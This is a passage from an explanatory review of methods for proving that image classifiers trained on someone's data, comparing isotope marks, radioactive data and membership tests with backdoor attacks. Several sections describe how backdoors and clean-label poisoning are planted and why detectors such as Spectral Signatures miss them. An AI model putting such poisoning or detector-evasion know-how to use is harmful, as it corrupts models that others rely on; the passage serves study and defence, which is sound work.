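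Two unused marks could easily have different effects, for example if one is a picture with colours or shapes that the model already associates with Taylor's face. Suppose that mark raises the probability of "Taylor" by 0.005 more than the external mark does, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between photos. With 250 photos the p-value is about 0.06, which is below the usual threshold of 0.1. With 1,000 photos it is about 0.0008, so using more photos makes the evidence for the false accusation look stronger. Repeating the test doesn't help, because each round uses new photos but the same two marks.

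Wenger and colleagues checked pairs of external marks on a CIFAR100 model with 30 marked classes. They report that the results were random, as expected, even with ten rounds. By "random" they mean that the true and false positive rates were about equal, so neither mark in a pair was systematically favoured. But equal rates don't show how often each mark won, which could have been 1% or 40% of the time.

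When Chen and Pattabiraman compared pairs of unused marks, the first mark significantly outdid the second about 36% of the time. The rate was similar when the order was reversed, so one mark significantly outdid the other in roughly seven out of ten comparisons. If unused marks all had the same effect and the rounds were independent, the rule of three successes in five rounds would give a false positive less than 1% of the time. When Chen and Pattabiraman lowered the p-value threshold from 0.1 to 0.00000001, the false positive rate fell to 1.9% and the true positive rate to 86.4%. They note that even such a strict threshold can't hold the false positive rate to a chosen level.

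By the ranking argument, one pair is not enough. If Taylor picks two pictures and tosses a coin to decide which to publish, the published mark has a 50% chance of having the larger effect even if it was not used. A test with two candidates can therefore only guarantee a false positive rate of at most 50%.

### Drawing one mark from 100

More candidates give a better guarantee. Taylor could proceed as follows:

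1. Choose 100 pictures as candidate marks, and decide exactly how the test will work.
2. Draw one picture at random, blend it into the selfies before posting them, and keep the other 99 private.
3. Once the model is public, blend each of the 100 pictures into the same celebrity photos at the same visibility, and record the average probability of "Taylor" for each picture.
4. Claim that the mark was in the training data only if the published picture has the highest average.

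If the company used no data with the mark, its model would have been the same whichever picture Taylor had picked at random. One of the 100 pictures has the largest effect on that model, and the chance that Taylor picked it is 1 in 100. The false positive rate is therefore 0.01, or less if a tie for the largest effect doesn't count as a positive. This holds even if some pictures naturally have much larger effects than others, because Taylor is no more likely to pick those.

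With 250 photos, this test needs 25,000 queries, ten times as many as the original. Taylor could use fewer photos, and the false positive rate would stay at 1%. But the averages would be noisier, so the test would be more likely to miss real use. A lower false positive rate requires more candidates, such as 1,000 for 0.1%.

The test is also harder to pass. Suppose training raises the average for Taylor's mark from 0.015 to 0.025, but one of the unused pictures naturally produces 0.03. Taylor's mark then ranks second, and the test fails to detect that it was used. Chen and Pattabiraman recommend a similar comparison with many unused marks, and they expect the isotope method to detect fewer cases under such a strict standard.

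The 1% holds only if the draw is truly random and Taylor treats all the candidates alike. A judge would also need evidence that Taylor fixed the list before publishing the mark, since someone could otherwise publish a mark, look for 99 weaker pictures and present those as the alternatives. Taylor could deposit the list with a notary before posting anything. Taylor also can't test many companies and report only the successes, because testing 100 companies that never used the mark would produce one false positive on average.

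The test also assumes that nobody else published the mark. If a stranger had already used one of the 100 pictures, the 1% limit on false claims would still hold, because Taylor was no more likely to pick that picture at random than any other. But if fans copy Taylor's mark onto their own pictures of Taylor, the company might train on those and on none of Taylor's selfies. The published picture could then come first because fans copied Taylor's pick, and the 1% limit would no longer hold for claims about the selfies.

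This is the Harry Potter problem again, but it matters less for a feature test. The fans' pictures have the mark, so a positive answer to the feature question would be correct, though it would be wrong to conclude from it that the company used Taylor's own photos.

Other work has applied random choice to text. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) describes drawing an invisible watermark from a set of candidates and ranking it against the rest. Readers can't see the watermark, so it is unlikely to influence what they write. *RepoMark* (2025) describes a method for computer code in which the owner makes two versions of every file and publishes one at random. If a model was trained on none of the files, each published version has an even chance of scoring higher than the unpublished one. If the published versions score higher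 for a large majority of many files, that is strong evidence that the data was used.

### Which copy, how many and from whom

If Taylor's mark comes first among the 100 and every assumption holds, Taylor has good evidence that the training data contained the mark, but still doesn't know which marked photos were in it, or how many. Taylor can't work out the number from the size of the effect, because that also depends on how visible the mark was, what share of Taylor's photos had it and how readily the model memorises. A few strongly marked selfies might have the same effect as many faintly marked ones.

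The result also doesn't show how the photos reached the company. The company might have scraped Taylor's account, found a friend's repost or bought a dataset from a broker. It might also have bought the trained model from a supplier and never handled the photos. The result doesn't show whether any of this was unlawful, or whether Taylor had agreed to it in a website's terms of service.

Taylor could narrow down the source by posting the same photos on different sites with a different mark for each site, as Wenger and colleagues suggest for face recognition databases. For the ranking test, Taylor could draw each site's mark from a separate list. If only one site's mark came first on its list, the photos probably originated there, though someone else might have copied them from that site before the company got them.

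## What separates a detectable mark from a backdoor?

When a company trains on Taylor's marked selfies, the mark changes the company's model. A backdoor attacker also changes a model, sometimes by altering training images in almost the same way. The clearest difference is that Taylor wants the mark to slightly shift the probability of one label, whereas the attacker wants the trigger to make the model output that label. Because this is a difference of degree, a strong mark can be hard to distinguish from a weak backdoor.

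### How an attacker plants a backdoor

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, demonstrated the basic attack. They imagined a customer who pays an outside firm to train a model, without knowing that the firm is dishonest. To attack a classifier of handwritten digits, they

1. picked some training images at random and copied them;
2. stamped a trigger on each copy, such as one bright pixel in the bottom right corner;
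3. gave the copies the label that they wanted the trigger to produce;
4. trained an ordinary network on the originals and the copies together.

An image of a 1 stamped with a bright pixel and labeled "5" looks like any other 1 except for the pixel, so the easiest way for the network to fit the false label is to link the pixel with "5".

The attack has to leave the model's accuracy on ordinary images intact, or the customer will notice. The trigger also has to work, which researchers measure with the attack success rate. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, define it as

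$$\text{attack success rate} = \Pr\left[f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \mid y \neq y_{\text{target}}\right]$$

where x is a new image with true label y, T(x) is the same image with the trigger, and f gives the model's top label. Images that really belong to the target class don't count, because the model should give them that label anyway.

Gu and colleagues tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error rate on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and more than 99.9% of the stamped digits got the attacker's label. They also attacked a detector of US traffic signs, using triggers about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored model classified 90% to 94% of stop signs with a trigger as speed limits. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 87% to 90%, compared with 90% for a clean model. When they photographed a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note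 stuck on it, the model classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

### Backdoors with correct labels

False labels can reveal a backdoor attack. Turner and colleagues hid 100 mislabelled images among 50,000, then used a simple classifier to rank all the images by how badly their labels fitted. Checking the 300 worst fits would have turned up about 20 of the planted images. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters images but keeps their correct labels, as Taylor also does.

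Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, showed that this can work. They chose a target digit and added a faint ramp, which brightens gradually from left to right, to between 20% and 40% of its training images. They then added the ramp to images of other digits and counted how often the model returned the target. The table gives the lowest and highest attack success rates among four target digits. The ramp's strength is the brightness it adds at the right-hand edge.

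| Share of the target digit's images altered | Strength 30 in training and testing | Strength 30 in training, 80 in testing |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23–77% | 44–93% |
| 30% | 49–73% | 87–92% |
| 40% | 69–91% | 90–99% |

The models still classified at least 97% of ordinary digits correctly. Below a share of 20%, the attack quickly became less effective.

Taylor's procedure is very similar, but uses a blended picture instead of the ramp. Some clean-label attacks require the attacker to have the model, its training data or a similar model to compute the altered images, and Wenger and colleagues argue that clean-label attacks are therefore unsuitable for someone like Taylor. But Barni and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows nothing about the network, and their ramp can be made without machine learning.

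Correct labels make a backdoor harder to plant. Turner and colleagues stamped a corner pattern on 1,250 of the 5,000 images in a CIFAR10 class and kept the labels. The attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. With false labels, about 75 stamped images were enough for a very effective attack. This is probably because a network can classify a correctly labelled picture of a bird from the bird itself, without using the trigger. Turner and colleagues got around this by distorting the images before stamping them. People could still recognise the birds, but they were harder for the network to classify, so it relied more on the trigger. With 75 distorted images, the attack success rate was above 50% for half of the classes.

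This also helps to explain why Taylor's mark has a small effect. Taylor's face already predicts the label "Taylor", so learning the mark can improve the model's predictions only a little. Experiments with Hello Kitty illustrate the difference labels can make. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) describes blending a Hello Kitty picture into photos of faces with the same formula that Taylor uses, then giving the photos a false label. After training on 115 such photos, with the picture at a visibility of 0.02, the attack succeeded 83% of the time when the attacker showed the picture at 0.2. When Wenger and colleagues used a Hello Kitty mark with correct labels, their verifier often couldn't detect it even at much higher visibility. The datasets and networks also differed, so the labels may not account for the whole gap.

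False labels therefore strengthen a backdoor, but an attacker can plant one without them.

### The same photo with a mark and with a trigger

This table extends the ten-label example from Wenger and colleagues, in which a mark raises label 7 from 0.01 to 0.10. The other numbers, including the whole backdoor row, are invented for comparison:

| | Label 0 | Label 7 | Each of the other eight labels | Top label |
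|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photo | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| With Taylor's mark | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 |
| With a backdoor trigger | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.005 | 7 |

If every photo behaved like this one, the mark's attack success rate would be zero, because label 7 would never be the top prediction. The isotope test would still detect the mark easily. If an external mark leaves label 7's probability at 0.01, the average difference between the two marks is 0.09. With 250 photos and a standard deviation of 0.2 in the differences, the t-statistic is about 7.1, which is very strong evidence that the marks have different effects.

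A strong backdoor would normally pass this test too. Suppose a trigger works on 90% of photos and gives the target label a probability of at least 0.85 on those photos. The target's average probability across all photos is then at least 0.765. If the average with a comparison pattern is 0.02, the average difference is at least 0.745. Each difference lies between −1 and 1, so the standard deviation can't be much more than 1, and with 250 photos the t-statistic is at least about 11.8.

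The difference could disappear if the comparison pattern resembles the trigger closely enough to set off the backdoor too. An attacker may also want any wrong answer rather than a particular one, as Gu and colleagues did in one of their traffic-sign experiments. In a model with many labels, the probability taken from the true label could then be spread so thinly over the others that a test of any one label would miss the increase.

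Passing the shift test doesn't show that a mark works as a backdoor. The test needs only a small average rise in a label's probability, while a backdoor has to push the target label above every other label in individual photos. Both depend on the same probabilities, though, so a mark can change some answers. If a borderline photo has label 0 at 0.48 and label 7 at 0.44, a rise of 0.09 is enough for label 7 to win. Wenger and colleagues write that a mark on an image of another class "will not change the model's classification decision", which is a fair description of a typical photo but can't be true of every photo.

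### Purpose, effect and act

Purpose, effect and act are three possible grounds for separating isotopes from backdoors, and they don't always give the same answer.

Taylor's purpose is to get evidence about the training data, while an attacker's is to make the model err. Wenger and colleagues rely on this distinction when they write that they do not aim to cause misclassification. Purpose matters for judging the people involved, but it does not affect the model. If Taylor and an attacker altered the same photos in the same way, and the company trained on them in the same way, the resulting models would be identical. Some data owners also plant real backdoors for a legitimate purpose, to prove that they own a dataset. *Dataset Ownership in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that such a backdoor inherently makes the model misclassify some inputs.

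The attack success rate measures a trigger's effect regardless of intent, and a model can respond to a trigger even if nobody attacked it. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes patterns that act like triggers in models trained on clean data. These patterns have the effect of a backdoor, but they aren't backdoors under the usual definition, which requires someone to have planted them.

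A backdoor attack changes a model, while membership inference normally only reads information from one. The isotope method does both, since Taylor adds something to the training data and later queries the model for signs of it. The abstract of the 2024 isotopes paper calls isotopes "an application of a particular type of data poisoning". The abstract of the 2022 preprint by Wenger and colleagues doesn't include that sentence.

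| | Purpose | Intended or observed effect | Change to the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Learn whether an example was used | None on the model | None |
| Feature test, natural feature | Learn whether any data with the feature was used | None on the model | None |
| Isotope | Learn whether marked data was used | A small rise in one label's probability | Altered images, correct labels |
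| Clean-label backdoor | Cause errors | The target label wins | Altered images, correct labels |
| BadNets | Cause errors | The target label wins | Altered images, false labels |
| Ownership backdoor | Prove ownership | The target label wins | Altered images, often false labels |
| Natural trigger | None | A wrong label wins | None |

A feature test is therefore a different kind of thing from a backdoor. It checks whether a model trained on, say, a photo with a pink background, and it doesn't change the model. The marking step of the isotope method is much closer to a backdoor, because it involves the same act as a clean-label attack and differs only in its purpose and the size of its effect.

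### When a mark starts to change the answer

The size of the effect depends partly on how clearly the tester shows the pattern. In one experiment in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, the researchers blended a pattern of random pixels into 115 falsely labelled training photos at a visibility of 0.2. The attack success rate was 1.8% when they showed the pattern at 0.1, 53.7% at 0.2 and 97.4% at 0.5, so someone who tested only at 0.1 would have concluded that there was almost no backdoor. The researchers counted a success only when the target label's probability exceeded 0.85, so the pattern may have raised that probability in many of the failures too.

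Turner and colleagues likewise found that whenever a faint trigger in their clean-label attack had a success rate above 20%, a fully visible version raised the rate to nearly 100%. Success also depends on the trigger's initial strength. In *A4O* (2025), the success rate fell for three types of trigger as the researchers made them fainter, and dropped sharply when they became very faint.

The isotope verifier makes the mark as visible in the test photos as it was in the training photos. A more visible version of Taylor's mark might make "Taylor" the model's top label, and then anyone who knew the mark could use it as a backdoor, even if Taylor never intended that. The main isotope experiments don't show how likely this is, because Wenger and colleagues measured the verifier's error rates and the model's accuracy, not an attack success rate. In the Data Taggants experiment, the bare patterns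 often brought the associated label into the model's top ten, which hints at the possibility but is well short of a reliable backdoor.

The share of marked images matters as well. In the isotope experiments, the model became less accurate on a class once about 60% of that class's images had the mark. The model's overall accuracy barely changed because the class was one of 100, so a company that checked only overall accuracy could miss the problem.

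Barni and colleagues want the model to treat a trigger as sufficient but not necessary for the target label. The model doesn't learn the trigger if too few images have it, but if too many do, the model relies on it instead of the real features of the class and makes mistakes when it is absent. When Turner and colleagues stamped the trigger on every image in a class, the model misclassified the entire class when the trigger was absent.

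Marking more than 60% of a class is thus a step towards the same failure. The person marking the images only has to mark more of them, which suggests that the difference between a harmless mark and one that causes errors is a matter of degree.

However, heavy marking makes the model fail to recognise ordinary pictures of the marked class, such as Taylor's unmarked selfies, whereas a backdoor makes it label other people's photos as Taylor. The fall in accuracy shows that a mark can change a model's top answers, but not that adding the mark to a stranger's photo would make the model return "Taylor".

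Taylor can avoid this side effect by marking fewer photos. In the PubFig experiments, marking 10% was enough for reliable detection at the usual visibility. A mark can therefore be detectable over a wide range of settings without noticeably harming the model.

### Why backdoor detectors miss the marks

If marks and triggers differ only in degree, a company might hope to find Taylor's selfies with a backdoor detector. Wenger and colleagues tried two detectors that examine the long list of numbers a network uses internally to represent each training image.

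Spectral Signatures comes from Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. For each label, it works as follows:

1. Average the representations of all the training images with that label, and subtract the average from each.
2. Find the direction in which the results vary most.
3. Score each image by the square of its distance from the average along that direction.
4. Remove the images with the highest scores and retrain the model.

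The method assumes that a poisoned class contains two groups, a large one of genuine images and a small one of mislabelled images with the trigger. Let ε be the share of poisoned images, and let σ² be an upper limit on how much either group varies in any direction. Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the groups reliably if their averages μ are far enough apart:

$$\lVert \mu_{\text{genuine}} - \mu_{\text{poisoned}} \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

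If 10% of the images are poisoned, the averages must be at least √60, or about 7.7, standard deviations apart for this guarantee to apply. A group of planes labelled "bird" might well be that far from the real birds. Taylor's marked and unmarked selfies all show Taylor, so there is much less reason to expect such a large gap.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) relies on a similar assumption. Its method, Activation Clustering, takes the last hidden layer's representations of the images under each label and splits them into two clusters. Chen and colleagues reason that a network gives genuine and poisoned images the same label for different reasons. It labels a real speed limit sign by that sign's own features, but it gives a poisoned stop sign the same label because of the stop sign's features together with a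 sticker. If the class is poisoned, the smaller cluster should therefore contain the poisoned images. But the method always produces two clusters, even when no images are poisoned, and an isotope has no features of another class that would reveal it.

Wenger and colleagues ran both detectors on CIFAR100 models with 25 marked classes. Recall is the share of marked images that a detector flagged, and precision is the share of flagged images that had a mark. At their usual setting of 10% of each marked class, 1,250 of the 50,000 training images had a mark, or 2.5%. This makes it possible to work out how well random flagging would do:

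| | Recall | Recall from random flagging | Precision | Precision from random flagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 0.011 | 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.025 |
| Activation Clustering | 0.322 | About 0.36 | 0.018 | 0.025 |

The random figure for Spectral Signatures is 0.05 because the researchers flagged the 5% of images with the highest scores. For Activation Clustering it is about 0.36 because the method flagged 36% of the unmarked images. Both detectors did worse than picking the same number of images at random. Spectral Signatures found about 14 of the 1,250 marked images, while random flagging would have found about 62. This is possibly because a mark gives the network extra evidence for the correct label, which would make a marked image look more typical of its class. Wenger and colleagues did not test this explanation.

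The results show that a company couldn't rely on these two methods to remove Taylor's selfies, but they don't settle whether an isotope is a backdoor, because the same methods also miss real backdoors that don't fit their assumptions. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested Spectral Signatures on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and let it flag 135. For most of the class pairs tested, it found none of the poisoned images. The paper attributes this to the lack of separation between the poisoned images and the genuine ones.

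Spectral Signatures is still used, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts it to models of computer code. Newer detectors also struggle with weak effects. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (Riaz and Yu, 2026) found that four detectors of different types lost their signal as a trigger's effect weakened, and that researchers had tested most detectors only on backdoors with high success rates. This supports the view that weak backdoors and marks are hard to detect for a similar reason, although Riaz and Yu did not test isotopes.

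A company can also inspect its own model's parameters, which doesn't require the trigger to strongly affect the outputs. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), such a detector flagged every backdoored model, but also two of six clean models until the researchers corrected for differences in how much training had changed each model. Taylor's mark would probably leave a fainter trace than those backdoors did, so finding it would require a more sensitive detector, which could produce more false alarms.

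## Which methods combine marking, membership inference and backdoors?

Some methods plant a backdoor to find out what a model was trained on, and others mark data so that a membership test works better. Their names don't always make clear what they detect, so it is more informative to look at what the tester changes before training and what they later submit to the model.

### A backdoor as proof of use

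Hu, Salcic and colleagues (2022), in *Membership Inference via Backdooring*, describe a method for someone who publishes labelled data. The owner

1. stamps a trigger, such as a small white square, on a few examples and changes their labels to a chosen target label;
2. publishes them with the rest of the data;
3. later stamps the trigger on 30 new examples and submits them to the suspect model;
4. claims that the model trained on the data if it returns the target label significantly more often than chance.

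With K labels, they take chance to be 1/K. If a share α of the m queries return the target label, the result is significant at a p-value threshold of 0.05 when

$$\sqrt{m-1}\,\left(\alpha-\tfrac{1}{K}\right) > t\,\sqrt{\alpha-\alpha^2}$$

where t is about 1.70 for 30 queries. With ten labels, α has to be just over 23.3%, so the owner needs eight hits in 30 queries.

| Data | Examples with the trigger | Hit rate, trained on them | Hit rate, not trained on them | Threshold |
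|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 images | 50 of 50,000 | 39.6% | 9.9% | 23.3% |
| Location records | 8 of 4,008 | 68.9% | 0.9% | 14.1% |
| Purchase records | 157 of 157,859 | 87.2% | 0.1% | 10.7% |

A hit rate above the threshold doesn't guarantee that 30 queries will be enough. At 39.6%, the owner would get at least eight hits about 95% of the time. With a different target label, the CIFAR10 hit rate was only 26.6%, so the test would succeed about 57% of the time and the owner would need more queries to make it reliable.

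Hu and colleagues call their method membership inference, but it is a feature test that uses a backdoor as its mark. The owner never submits any of the published examples to the model. A positive result shows that the model links the trigger with the target label. That is evidence that the training set held some of the marked examples, but it doesn't show which ones.

Because a backdoor changes the model's top answer, the owner needs only 30 queries and no probabilities, whereas the isotope test takes 2,500 queries. But the owner has to control the labels, which Taylor can't do. The comparison with chance is also weak protection against a false accusation, since a trigger might naturally push a model towards one label. Hu and colleagues calculate that two owners would pick the same 20-bit trigger only about once in a million times, but that doesn't rule out a natural bias in the model.

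### Watermarks that identify a leaked copy

A company that licenses a labelled dataset controls the labels, so it can plant a backdoor as a watermark and look for it in other people's models. But anyone who discovers the trigger can use it to control those models. One variant avoids this by making the trigger cause errors without steering the model towards any particular label. Another keeps the correct labels and distorts the images before adding the trigger, much as Turner and colleagues did in their clean-label attack.

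Wegerhoff, Shapira and colleagues, in *DataDetective*, extend the idea to an owner who shares a dataset with many partners and wants to know whose copy leaked. Every copy has the same set of triggers, but the labels attached to them differ. In one partner's copy, images with a small duck might have the label "cat" and images with an apple the label "truck". In another's, the labels might be "cat" and "ship". With L available labels and k triggers there are Lᵏ combinations, so N partners require

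$$k \ge \frac{\log N}{\log L}$$

Ten labels and five triggers are enough to distinguish 100,000 partners. For each trigger, the owner first compares the labels the model returns for ordinary images with those it returns for the same images with the trigger added. If they differ, the owner takes the most common label under the trigger and runs a paired t-test to check whether the trigger raises that label's probability. This is similar to the isotope test, except that the comparison images are unmarked.

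In experiments on three image collections with 10 to 30 labels, Wegerhoff and colleagues recovered between 98% and 100% of the trigger-label pairs. Putting five triggers on a total of 1% of the images was enough. The test identified the pairs even in one set of models where the triggers changed the answer to the target label only 43% of the time. Two partners' combinations may differ in only one pair, so one mistake could implicate the wrong partner. An owner with few partners could reduce this risk by choosing combinations that differ in several pairs.

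An ordinary membership test would help little here because the copies contain almost the same images. DataDetective can tell them apart because each copy has its own feature, a combination of triggers and labels. A positive result points to a copy but doesn't show how the trainer got it, since the partner may have sold it or been hacked. Two partners could also find the altered images by comparing their copies.

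Wegerhoff and colleagues also tried less conspicuous triggers by having an image generator paint a bee, a baseball or a Swiss flag into each scene. When they asked ChatGPT to look for anything suspicious, it flagged 13 of 15 images with a white square but only one of 15 with a painted object. The painted triggers worked 57% of the time. However, a model might also respond to real bees.

### Radioactive data

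*Radioactive data* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2020) marks images without a visible trigger or false labels. An image classifier turns an image x into a list of d numbers, its features φ(x), then scores each label by multiplying these features by that label's weights w and adding up the results. Training on the marked images leaves a trace in those weights.

For each label, the owner draws a random direction u in the space of features. Using an existing network, the owner then adjusts the pixels of some images so that their features move in that direction. The altered image x̃ minimises

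$$-(\phi(\tilde x)-\phi(x))\cdot u + \lambda_1\lVert \tilde x-x\rVert + \lambda_2\lVert \phi(\tilde x)-\phi(x)\rVert$$

within a fixed limit on how much any pixel may change. The first term rewards movement along u. The other two penalise visible changes to the image and large changes to its features, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each penalty counts.

Training builds the weights for a label, w, partly from the features of images with that label, so if those features lean towards u, w will too. The owner measures this with the cosine of the angle between u and w, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For a model that never trained on the marked images, u is a random direction, so the cosine averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√d. With 512 features, that is about 0.044, and a cosine of 0.15 would have a p-value of about 0.0003. The owner then combines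 the p-values for all the labels.

A newly trained network arranges its features differently from the one that made the marks. Sablayrolles and colleagues therefore run ordinary images through both networks to estimate a linear conversion between their features. On ImageNet, they made marks with one type of network and tested three others. With 1% of the images marked, the p-values ranged from about 0.007 to 10⁻⁷, and with 10% marked they were all below 10⁻³³. By contrast, Wenger and colleagues found that the marks did not transfer to another type of network on CIFAR100.

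These p-values limit false accusations just as drawing one mark from 100 candidates does, because they come from the owner's random draw of u.

The main test requires the model's parameters, but Sablayrolles and colleagues also describe two tests that need only its outputs. The first is to compare the model's loss on marked and unmarked images and see whether it is lower on the marked ones. They report that this works once about 20% of the training set is marked, although in the caption of their graph they describe the difference as near zero at that level. The second is distillation, where the owner trains a copy to imitate the suspect model's probabilities and then inspects the copy's parameters. This gave a p-value of about 0.03 with 1% of the images marked and below 0.001 with 2%.

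Sablayrolles and colleagues test whether a model was trained on any radioactive data, so their test is feature-level. The feature is a direction in a network's internal representation rather than a visible pattern. They acknowledge that marking correctly labelled images resembles a clean-label backdoor attack, but their method has no trigger that changes the model's answer.

They also tried a trigger, blending a pattern of random noise into correctly labelled ImageNet pictures. The model was more confident about pictures with the pattern in about 90% of cases, but any similar noise had the same effect, so the result couldn't show whose pattern the model had trained on. The isotope test uses an external mark to guard against the same problem.

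### Data taggants

Data taggants, the method of Bouaziz and colleagues, let a dataset's owner test a model using only queries. The owner creates secret test images, unlike anything in the dataset, and pairs each with a randomly chosen label. The owner then makes small changes to correctly labelled training images, calculated so that a model trained on them will give the secret images their paired labels. To test a model, the owner submits the secret images and checks whether it returns those labels.

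Because the labels are random, the probability of a match by luck is easy to calculate. If a model has 1,000 labels and never trained on the dataset, the label paired with each secret image has a 1% chance of being among the model's top ten predictions for that image. With 20 secret images, three or more matches would happen by luck only about 0.1% of the time.

This method's hidden response to secret inputs resembles a backdoor, but each secret input is a complete image rather than a trigger that someone can add to ordinary images. The response therefore offers no obvious way to make a model misread a stop sign. A positive result shows that the trainer used the altered dataset or a sufficient part of it, but not that the trainer used any specific image.

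### Marking photos before a membership test

MembershipTracker, by Chen and Pattabiraman, is meant for someone like Taylor. It was motivated by how much ordinary membership tests miss. The likelihood-ratio attack with 128 shadow models found 27.21% of a CIFAR100 classifier's training images at a false positive rate of 0.1%, so Taylor would miss most of the photos even with shadow models.

Chen and Pattabiraman make the photos easier to memorise and then test them as a group:

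1. Taylor draws a random pattern of 16 coloured stripes and blends it into each selfie at a strength of 0.3.
2. Taylor adds a faint, wavy texture called Perlin noise, which changes each pixel by at most 8 of the 255 brightness levels.
3. After posting the selfies and waiting for the model's release, Taylor submits them and averages the model's loss on the label "Taylor".
4. Taylor puts other random stripes and noise on other people's photos, sorts these into groups of the same size and computes the average loss for each group.
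5. The test is positive if Taylor's average is lower than those of all the groups, or of all but a small chosen share.

The stripes make the selfies unusual, and the noise weakens their ordinary features, so the model has to rely more on the stripes. In an experiment with 100 users who each contributed 25 of 25,000 training images, each step helped:

| What the test uses | True positive rate at a 1% false positive rate |
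|---|---|
| Single unmarked images | 1.28% |
| Single images with stripes | 16.44% |
| Single images with stripes and noise | 57.8% |
| Average over a user's 25 images with stripes and noise | 100% |

Averaging may matter more than marking. When each user had 15 images, a test that caught every user had a false positive rate of 20.47% with marks alone, 0.34% with averaging alone, and zero with both. Marks made more difference for users with only five images, cutting the averaged test's false positive rate from 7.18% to 0.64%.

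In the main experiments, the method detected every user on five image datasets with no false positives. It did the same on ImageNet, for both a conventional network and a vision transformer, with 1,000 users who each contributed 125 images, or less than 0.01% of the training set. For the conventional network, 63 images per user were still enough, while 32 gave a true positive rate above 75% at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

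Taylor could use the test even when a service returns only its top label. Chen and Pattabiraman counted each correct answer as a loss of 0 and each wrong one as 1. The model labelled all the users' marked images correctly but only 22% of the comparison images, and the false positive rate was 0.04%.

The perfect scores warrant some caution. The method produced no false positives among 5,000 comparison groups, but these groups were not independent because they were repeatedly drawn from the same limited pool of images. The CIFAR100 model was also heavily overfitted, with an accuracy above 99% on training images and about 66% on new ones. This makes memorisation easier to detect, although the ImageNet results suggest that the method doesn't depend on such a small dataset.

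The most effective countermeasure was fine-tuning on clean images. It made no difference when only one user had marked photos, but with 25 users, fine-tuning on 20,000 extra images raised the false positive rate needed to detect all 25 to 42.84%, without lowering the model's accuracy. A company that routinely updates its model could therefore defeat the test unintentionally. Training on only some of each user's photos weakened the test less. The false positive rate was 0.34% when the trainer used half of each user's 50 photos and 2.42% when it used 30%.

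MembershipTracker is closer to membership inference than isotopes are, because Taylor submits the marked selfies themselves to the model. But the result applies to the set as a whole, as in dataset inference, and doesn't prove that the company used each selfie. The model may also be responding partly to the stripes, which all the selfies share.

In one experiment, Chen and Pattabiraman used comparison photos that the model had trained on in unmarked form. When they added new stripes and noise to these photos, the model's accuracy on them fell from over 99% to under 30%, and MembershipTracker still worked perfectly. The test therefore detects training on the marked versions, so if the company had collected only unmarked copies of the same selfies, Taylor should expect a negative result.

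### Poisoning to expose someone else's data

*Truth Serum* (2022), by Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, uses a similar idea to attack other people's privacy. Suppose an attacker has a copy of Taylor's beach selfie and wants to know whether a company trained on it. The attacker adds several copies to the training data with the false label "Alex". If the company also trained on the original, labelled "Taylor", the model has to fit it as an exception to the other copies. This makes the original's effect on the model larger and easier to detect. *SNAP* poisons the training data in much the same way, but to detect a property of the data instead of a single example.

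Chen and Pattabiraman tried this on CIFAR100 with 15 mislabelled copies for each target. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the true positive rate rose from 0% to 36%. They did not use shadow models, and an attacker who did could probably do better.

Despite the false labels, this is membership inference. The attacker submits the selfie itself, and a positive result means that the company had a correctly labelled copy of it. The attacker corrupts the training data, as a backdoor attacker does, but has no trigger to use on new images.

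MembershipTracker creates a milder version of the same risk. Chen and Pattabiraman warn that anyone who has a copy of the marked photos can more easily tell whether a model was trained on them, so people who are happy to share their data for training shouldn't mark it.

### What each method requires

| Method | Must the tester set labels? | Share of the training set marked or added | Access for the test | Computing |
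|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotopes | No | About 0.1% on CIFAR100 and 0.01% on ImageNet, for one label | Probabilities or ranked labels | No training |
| Membership Inference via Backdooring | Yes | 0.1–0.2% | Top label | No training |
| DataDetective | Yes | 1% | Probabilities | No training |
| Radioactive data | No, but must know them | 1% or more | Parameters, or probabilities for distillation | An existing network to make the marks; distillation means training a copy |
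| MembershipTracker | No | 0.005–0.1% | Probabilities or top label | No training, but many queries |
| *Truth Serum* | Yes | 15 copies per target in the CIFAR100 test | Probabilities | Shadow models for the strongest attacks |

The isotope figures come from marking 10% of one label's images, the share that Wenger and colleagues usually use. On ImageNet that is about 130 images, close to the 125 marked per user in the MembershipTracker experiment. But MembershipTracker needs far more queries: 125,000 for 5,000 comparison groups of 25 images. Taylor could use fewer groups, but the threshold would be less precise.

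Data taggants, like radioactive data, suit an owner who can alter a labelled dataset and has the skills to calculate the changes.

Little of this has been tried outside research settings. In *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey of ways to protect images, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) rate the evidence for radioactive data and three backdoor watermarks as "benchmark-scale". They argue that the hardest part in practice is telling misuse from innocent causes, such as duplicated web images and datasets that resemble each other.

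### Correcting the isotope paper's comparison

Wenger and colleagues include a table that rates earlier methods on five requirements. A user shouldn't have to know other people's data, change labels, know the model when marking or have more than query access when testing, and should be able to use the method alone. In their table, only isotopes meet all five. Several entries need correcting:

| Method | Requirement | Met in the 2024 table? | Corrected | Reason |
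|---|---|---|---|---|
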